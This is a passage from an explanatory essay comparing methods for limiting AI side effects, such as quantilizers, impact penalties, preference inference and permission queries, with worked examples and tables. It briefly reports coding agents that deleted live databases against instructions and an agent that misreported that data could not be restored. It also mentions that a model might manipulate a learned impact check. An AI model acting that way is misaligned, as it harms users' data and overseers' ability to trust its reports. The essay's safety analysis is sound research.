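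The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm. This assumption is hard to meet when the agent itself may be mistaken, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore his data. A better plan also cannot restore files if no copy exists, so recovery depends on someone having made the earlier actions reversible.

### What resembles an impact penalty

The changes that Replit and Railway announced restrict what an agent can reach or delay what it does. None of them is an impact penalty in the formal sense, because they subtract nothing from the agent's score. The KL penalties that developers use in training are part of the objective, but they measure changes in the model's outputs, not in a user's files.

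The closest equivalents to impact penalties are in the tests of these agents. SABench counts any change the user did not authorise as a side effect. Its designers listed the desired changes for each task, which avoids the old problem of penalising the task's own benefits. This works for 201 prepared tasks in software that records every change, but a user with a new request would have to supply the list. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives an office agent a negative score for irreversible harmful actions and zero for doing nothing, as a penalty with an inaction baseline would. Both tests score the agent only after it has acted, so the scores do not affect its choice of actions. Developers could use such scores as a training penalty, though the shop experiment suggests that the resulting caution might not extend to unfamiliar tools.

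A rule that requires confirmation for destructive actions resembles relative reachability in treating permanent losses as special. But the rule doesn't distinguish between deleting a draft and deleting a company's records. The user has to make that judgement, taking over the role of the penalty weight.

Delaying a deletion by 48 hours changes its impact, because the old state remains reachable during that time. This could weaken a reachability penalty. An agent that looked only a few hours ahead would incur almost no penalty for deleting a database, even though the data would disappear two days later if nobody noticed.

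## Where the proposals share gaps and where they differ

The formal proposals, unlike the restrictions that Replit and Railway added, measure how far an agent's behaviour or its effects depart from something designers already trust. They differ in what they measure, what designers must supply and how much testing they have had.

| | Quantilizer | KL penalty | Armstrong and Levinstein's low impact | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
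|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How much more likely each action becomes | Average change in a model's outputs | Predictable differences in the world | Loss of reachable states | Changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals |
| Safe reference | Trusted actions, usually people's | The original model | The world with the AI off | The world if the agent does nothing | One step of doing nothing |
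| What designers supply | Base distribution and q | Original model and β | Long list of variables, and μ | Description of states, and λ | Other goals, and λ |
| Guarantee | Expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary amount | No cap on rare actions unless rewards are bounded | No limit on harm | No limit on harm | No limit on harm |
| Where tested | Three games and a small grid | Language models | Thought experiments | Small grids | Small grids and SafeLife |
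| Typical failure | Harmful plans outnumber good ones among the top scorers | A rare disaster becomes far more likely | No weight gives safe and useful behaviour | Too many states to compare | The agent builds a helper |

The quantilizer and the KL penalty limit an agent's behaviour, while the other three proposals limit its effects, so each kind of limit allows plans that the other would stop. Suppose an agent needs a document from a locked archive. It could exploit a flaw in the electronic lock, copy the document and leave everything as it was. This plan would have almost no impact, but a quantilizer would rarely choose it because few people would. Now suppose a manager asks an agent to cut costs. People often do this by closing a branch office, so a quantilizer might well propose it, but an impact penalty could discourage it because of the lost jobs.

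Designers could combine quantilizers with low-impact AI, for example by sampling plans from a trusted distribution and rejecting those with a large predicted impact. This would help only with weaknesses that the two approaches don't share, and they share several.

### Borrowed values

All of these methods start from something acceptable that already contains much of what the objective leaves out. Movers step around vases because they care about them, so a record of their movements protects vases without mentioning them. The inaction baseline is appealing for a similar reason because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an agent is more likely to spoil what people have arranged by acting than by doing nothing.

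The starting point also contains people's mistakes. Suppose a factory's staff skip a safety check on one day in 20. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could skip it on half of all days if skipping raised output. Or suppose the factory has leaked solvent into a river for years. The leak would continue if a low-impact agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for ignoring it. An impact measure that counts every change would even penalise the agent for repairing the leak.

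For jobs such as driving, where doing nothing is dangerous, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a safe default policy. They warn that this can take a long time and is not always feasible, and they think researchers must solve the problem before anyone uses impact penalties for such jobs. Designing a default may be easier than it sounds, because the policy has to be safe but doesn't have to do the job well. A car that slows down and stops at the roadside doesn't finish its trip, but it is a much better baseline than a car with nobody steering. The policy would still have to account for places where stopping is dangerous, such as level crossings.

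### The chemical plant

A trusted baseline does not determine which departures from it are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the same product, but each produces different waste.

Suppose two reactions each make 100 tonnes of product a day, worth one point per tonne. The clean reaction also releases 40 tonnes of oxygen, which harms nobody. The toxic reaction releases 10 tonnes of poison, and each tonne does 50 points of harm that the objective does not record. The true utilities are therefore 100 for the clean reaction and −400 for the toxic one. The agent subtracts λ points for each tonne of by-product, so it scores the clean reaction 100 − 40λ and the toxic one 100 − 10λ. The highest score in each row is in bold.

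| Penalty weight λ | Plant idle | Clean reaction | Toxic reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **100** | **100** |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | **90** |
| 5 | 0 | −100 | **50** |
| 12 | **0** | −380 | −20 |

The agent chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant down for any λ above 10. No value makes it prefer the clean reaction. The penalty can even cause the harm. If the clean reaction made 110 tonnes of product, an agent with no penalty would choose it, but any λ between one third and 10 would make it switch to the toxic one.

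Mass is a crude measure, and other measures might do better here. If the poison kills the fish in a river, relative reachability counts the loss of every state with living fish, provided the state description includes fish. Lindner and colleagues note that attainable utility preservation lets designers choose goals that reflect what they value. But choosing goals that cover every kind of harm is much the same task as writing R_env, the part of the reward that designers tend to get wrong.

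Irreversibility is an imperfect sign of harm too. Eradicating a disease makes it hard to return to any state in which the disease still circulates, so relative reachability would treat the eradication as a loss. Lindner and colleagues note that if the plant's AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so, even though people would want it to. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely.

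The designer could repair the example by weighting each kind of waste by its harm per tonne. With weights of 0 for oxygen and 50 for the poison, and λ = 1, the agent's scores equal the true utilities. But someone has to know those weights, including one for any by-product that nobody expected.

### Learning which changes people mind

The missing weights could come from people's behaviour or their answers to questions. Shah and colleagues infer Alice's preferences from the state of her room, where an intact vase would be unlikely if she didn't care about breaking it. If someone indifferent to vases had a 30% chance of breaking it on each crossing of the room, it would survive ten crossings with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Finding it intact after Alice has crossed ten times is therefore strong evidence that she avoids breaking vases.

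The paper compares this method with two impact penalties. In the toy-train world, the robot can crush a moving train. In the battery worlds, the train stops unless the robot uses up a battery, and the robot's stated reward may or may not mention this. In the apple world, the robot has no stated task but sees a basket of picked apples.

| Method | Vase | Toy train | Battery, stated | Battery, unstated | Apples | Distant vase |
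|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for any change | Passes | Fails | Small weight only | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Small weight only | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Inferred preferences | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in place. Both penalties counted battery use as damage, so they suppressed a side effect people wanted.

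Inference can miss more than the distant vase, which Alice had no reason to go near. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer this preference. A penalty for large changes would protect the oxygen, which is a good reason to see the two approaches as complementary. A robot that infers tasks might also carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

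Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), have the agent ask a person which features of the world it may change, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It leaves the rest alone until a person gives permission. It can ask one question about a limited number of features, and it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

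Suppose a route that touches nothing takes 20 steps, crossing a carpet cuts this to 8, and moving a box cuts it to 12. The agent may ask about one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden but moving the box was allowed and would have saved 8 steps. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that moving the box is forbidden but crossing the carpet was allowed and would have saved 12. The agent therefore asks about the carpet.

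The algorithm first discards features that no optimal route would change, so the agent doesn't ask about a box in a far corner. In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the algorithm's questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search, and its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when there were many relevant features. The researchers also suggest a category for features that the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end. This would let the shopping robot open the front door but require it to close the door again, whereas the stepwise baseline fails to encourage closing it.

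The agent is guaranteed to change nothing without permission only if its model of the world is complete and the list of features includes everything people care about. A vase left off the list, for example, has no protection. In the worst case, the computation also grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers an agent that has no policy it knows to be safe. The agent tries to ask about as few features as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

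Permission is all or nothing, but people may tolerate a little dirt on a rug to save a lot of time. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) have the agent learn a penalty for each side effect from feedback. The user sets a slack, δ, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest learned penalty among those whose expected task score is within δ of the best. In the vase example, going around loses two points, so a slack of 2 is enough to save the vase, and the agent does not need to know whether the vase is worth 50 points or a million.

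Each kind of feedback has a bias. Someone who only approves or rejects actions does not reveal how serious each harm is. Demonstrations give no information about states the demonstrator never visits. Corrections taught the agent efficiently in simulated box-pushing and driving, but they require someone to watch it constantly.

The method covers only harms that are immediate and not catastrophic. It also ranks the task above its side effects, so an agent would cause a disaster if avoiding it reduced task performance by more than the slack allows. Designers can reverse the ranking. In an example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a fixed penalty lets an agent cut through an unsafe region to shorten its path, while a strict ranking with risk first makes it go around the region.

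Saisubramanian and colleagues also suggest changing the surroundings instead of the agent. The agent shows a person some sample routes, and the person makes small adjustments, such as covering a rug that the robot would dirty. This can prevent harms that the agent could not otherwise avoid, and the agent doesn't have to learn anything. But the person must predict the agent's behaviour from a few samples.

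More recent work looks at how to collect feedback and how to keep what the agent has learned. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what format. The robot groups similar states and asks more often in groups where its predictions were wrong. It picks a format, such as approvals, corrections or rankings, by weighing how informative each has been against the effort it takes. In four simulated tasks, the method caused about the same amount of harm as the alternatives, or less. The researchers assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate, and have not yet checked this with real users.

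In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) studies whether a learned judgement of harm survives further training. One network teaches another in a small simulated world where people ask for water. The second network learns how acceptable each action is for the people it affects, and a veto then restricts it to the acceptable actions. Across tests in this world and a second one involving speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. A fixed penalty could replace the veto only if the agent's possible gains were bounded. Armstrong and Levinstein capped the task score for the same reason.

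Balogh also proves that a network learns the same behaviour whatever counts as harm if neither its objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people. Someone must therefore supply that information. In Balogh's world, the researcher did so in advance, with a fixed definition of harm and a description of 27 kinds of situation. The guarantees also require a correct model of each action's consequences, so they offer little assurance about an agent in an unfamiliar office.

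### Who pays for caution

Avoiding side effects usually slows a task or raises its cost. The table gives the average cost of completing three of Anand and Saisubramanian's tasks, where each move typically adds one point.

| Task | Ignoring side effects | Perfect knowledge of side effects | Learning from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| Room with vases | 36.0 | 54.5 | 63.0 |
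| Pushing a box | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.2 |

Learning from feedback increased task time by 36%, 75% and 16%, although the navigation result varied widely between runs. The researchers conclude that their method does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with the increases of 36% and 75%. Better learning would not remove most of the extra time, since a robot with perfect knowledge also took much longer.

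Whether a developer will accept lower performance to avoid side effects depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose two companies run delivery robots that take 60 steps an hour. The careless company's robot makes six deliveries an hour by going through a vase each time, and the careful company's robot makes five by going around. If customers deduct the price of broken vases from what they pay, the careful company does better. If the vases belong to neighbours who cannot tell whose robot broke them, the careless company can charge less and take its rival's customers.

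Naiff and Goel call lost performance an "alignment tax" and accept it as the result of erring on the side of caution. That seems reasonable for a single developer. A developer with competitors can accept the loss more easily if its rivals accept it too. Whether they do depends more on liability and regulation than on the formula for impact.

KL penalties are common while impact penalties remain in test environments, perhaps partly because a KL penalty often improves the product. A language model that optimises too hard against its reward model gives worse answers, so developers have a commercial reason to use a KL penalty even if they don't care about side effects.

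### Many agents with little impact

Several agents can together do serious damage even if each one has a low impact. Suppose a lake can replace 500 tonnes of fish a year, and 1,000 AI-run boats each catch one tonne. Each agent compares the actual world with one in which its own boat stays in port and the total catch is 999 tonnes instead of 1,000. The fish die out either way, so no agent is penalized for it.

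Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this danger and suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this a patch for one problem and say it does not prove that no others remain. It might stop agents from relying on one another to carry out a harmful plan, but it does not seem to stop their separate harms from adding up. An agent that ignores the other boats compares catching one tonne with catching nothing and finds the lake safe either way, even if the combined catch would damage it.

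The penalty would count the loss if it compared the whole fleet with a world without it. This is similar to treating a delivery company's vans as a single quantilizer, and it is feasible when one company controls all the agents. If 1,000 owners each run one boat, they need to agree on a limit to the total catch, which no owner can impose alone.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier case in which the agents cooperate. It focuses on side effects that arise when a few of the agents interact, and uses models of human feedback to learn which ones to avoid. As in single-agent work, performance on each task may drop by only a set amount. In two simulated settings, agents that coordinated avoided side effects better than agents that did not. The method doesn't address competitors who have no reason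 to coordinate.

### Whether impact needs a value-neutral measure

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to limit impact without listing everything people value. Language models have since learned a lot about human preferences from text and can usually explain why someone would object to a broken vase or a poisoned river, so it may seem better to use that knowledge directly.

The strongest reason to do so is that designers already put human values into the supposedly neutral measures through their choice of variables, goals or baseline. Naiff and Goel instead propose learning the measure of impact from human ratings. Developers could fine-tune a language model on these ratings or train a separate classifier. In the chemical plant, people would presumably rate the poison's impact as high and the oxygen's as low, regardless of their masses.

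Naiff and Goel still want to learn impact rather than the whole of human values, because they expect it to be easier. An agent that stays in the low-impact region needs accurate ratings mainly in that region, and overestimating impact only makes it perform worse. The measure can also rely on indirect signs. People may not care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so much else that it is a useful warning. People who disagree about whether an event is good, such as supporters and opponents of an invasion, may also still agree that it is important.

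Where ratings differ, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest one. This could work for a household, but in a city somebody will object strongly to almost anything. The penalty would also discourage good side effects that everyone rates as big changes, such as the removal of a large amount of carbon dioxide. Naiff and Goel partly address this by suggesting that agents avoid high-impact actions only when the actions' value is low or very uncertain, but the agent then has to estimate value as well as impact.

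There is also a good argument for keeping a measure that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A model can know what people want and still act against it, as the coding agents did when they deleted live databases despite instructions that ruled this out. Naiff and Goel warn that a model trained to pass a learned impact check may manipulate the check or exploit its errors. A simple count of deleted files would probably make different errors. If a learned judge misses one harmful action in 100 and the count misses one in five, the two together miss one in 500, as long as their errors are independent. Two judgements from the same model would probably miss many of the same actions.

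Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, also wants a general limit but doubts that impact measures can provide it. These measures require an agent to observe the state of the world, and researchers have applied them mainly to simple environments. Osogami would instead restrict how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own, and would allow longer sequences only if they were similar enough to ones with a record of very low risk.

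Actions are easier to count than effects, but the proposal assumes that developers can identify and exclude harmful individual actions in advance. That may be hard, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database through an ordinary programming interface. The proposal also needs a record of low-risk sequences, which is another trusted reference that a new kind of task would not have.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a way to use a general impact measure without treating every large change as bad. Designers could have the agent ask a person when the measured impact is high, instead of subtracting that impact from its score. If the chemical plant's AI had to ask before releasing more than five tonnes of anything, it would ask about both reactions, and someone who knows the chemistry would permit the oxygen and refuse the poison. Mass works here as a reason to ask, even though it failed as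 a penalty. The rule would still miss two tonnes of a stronger poison, and it depends on the person reading the question before answering.
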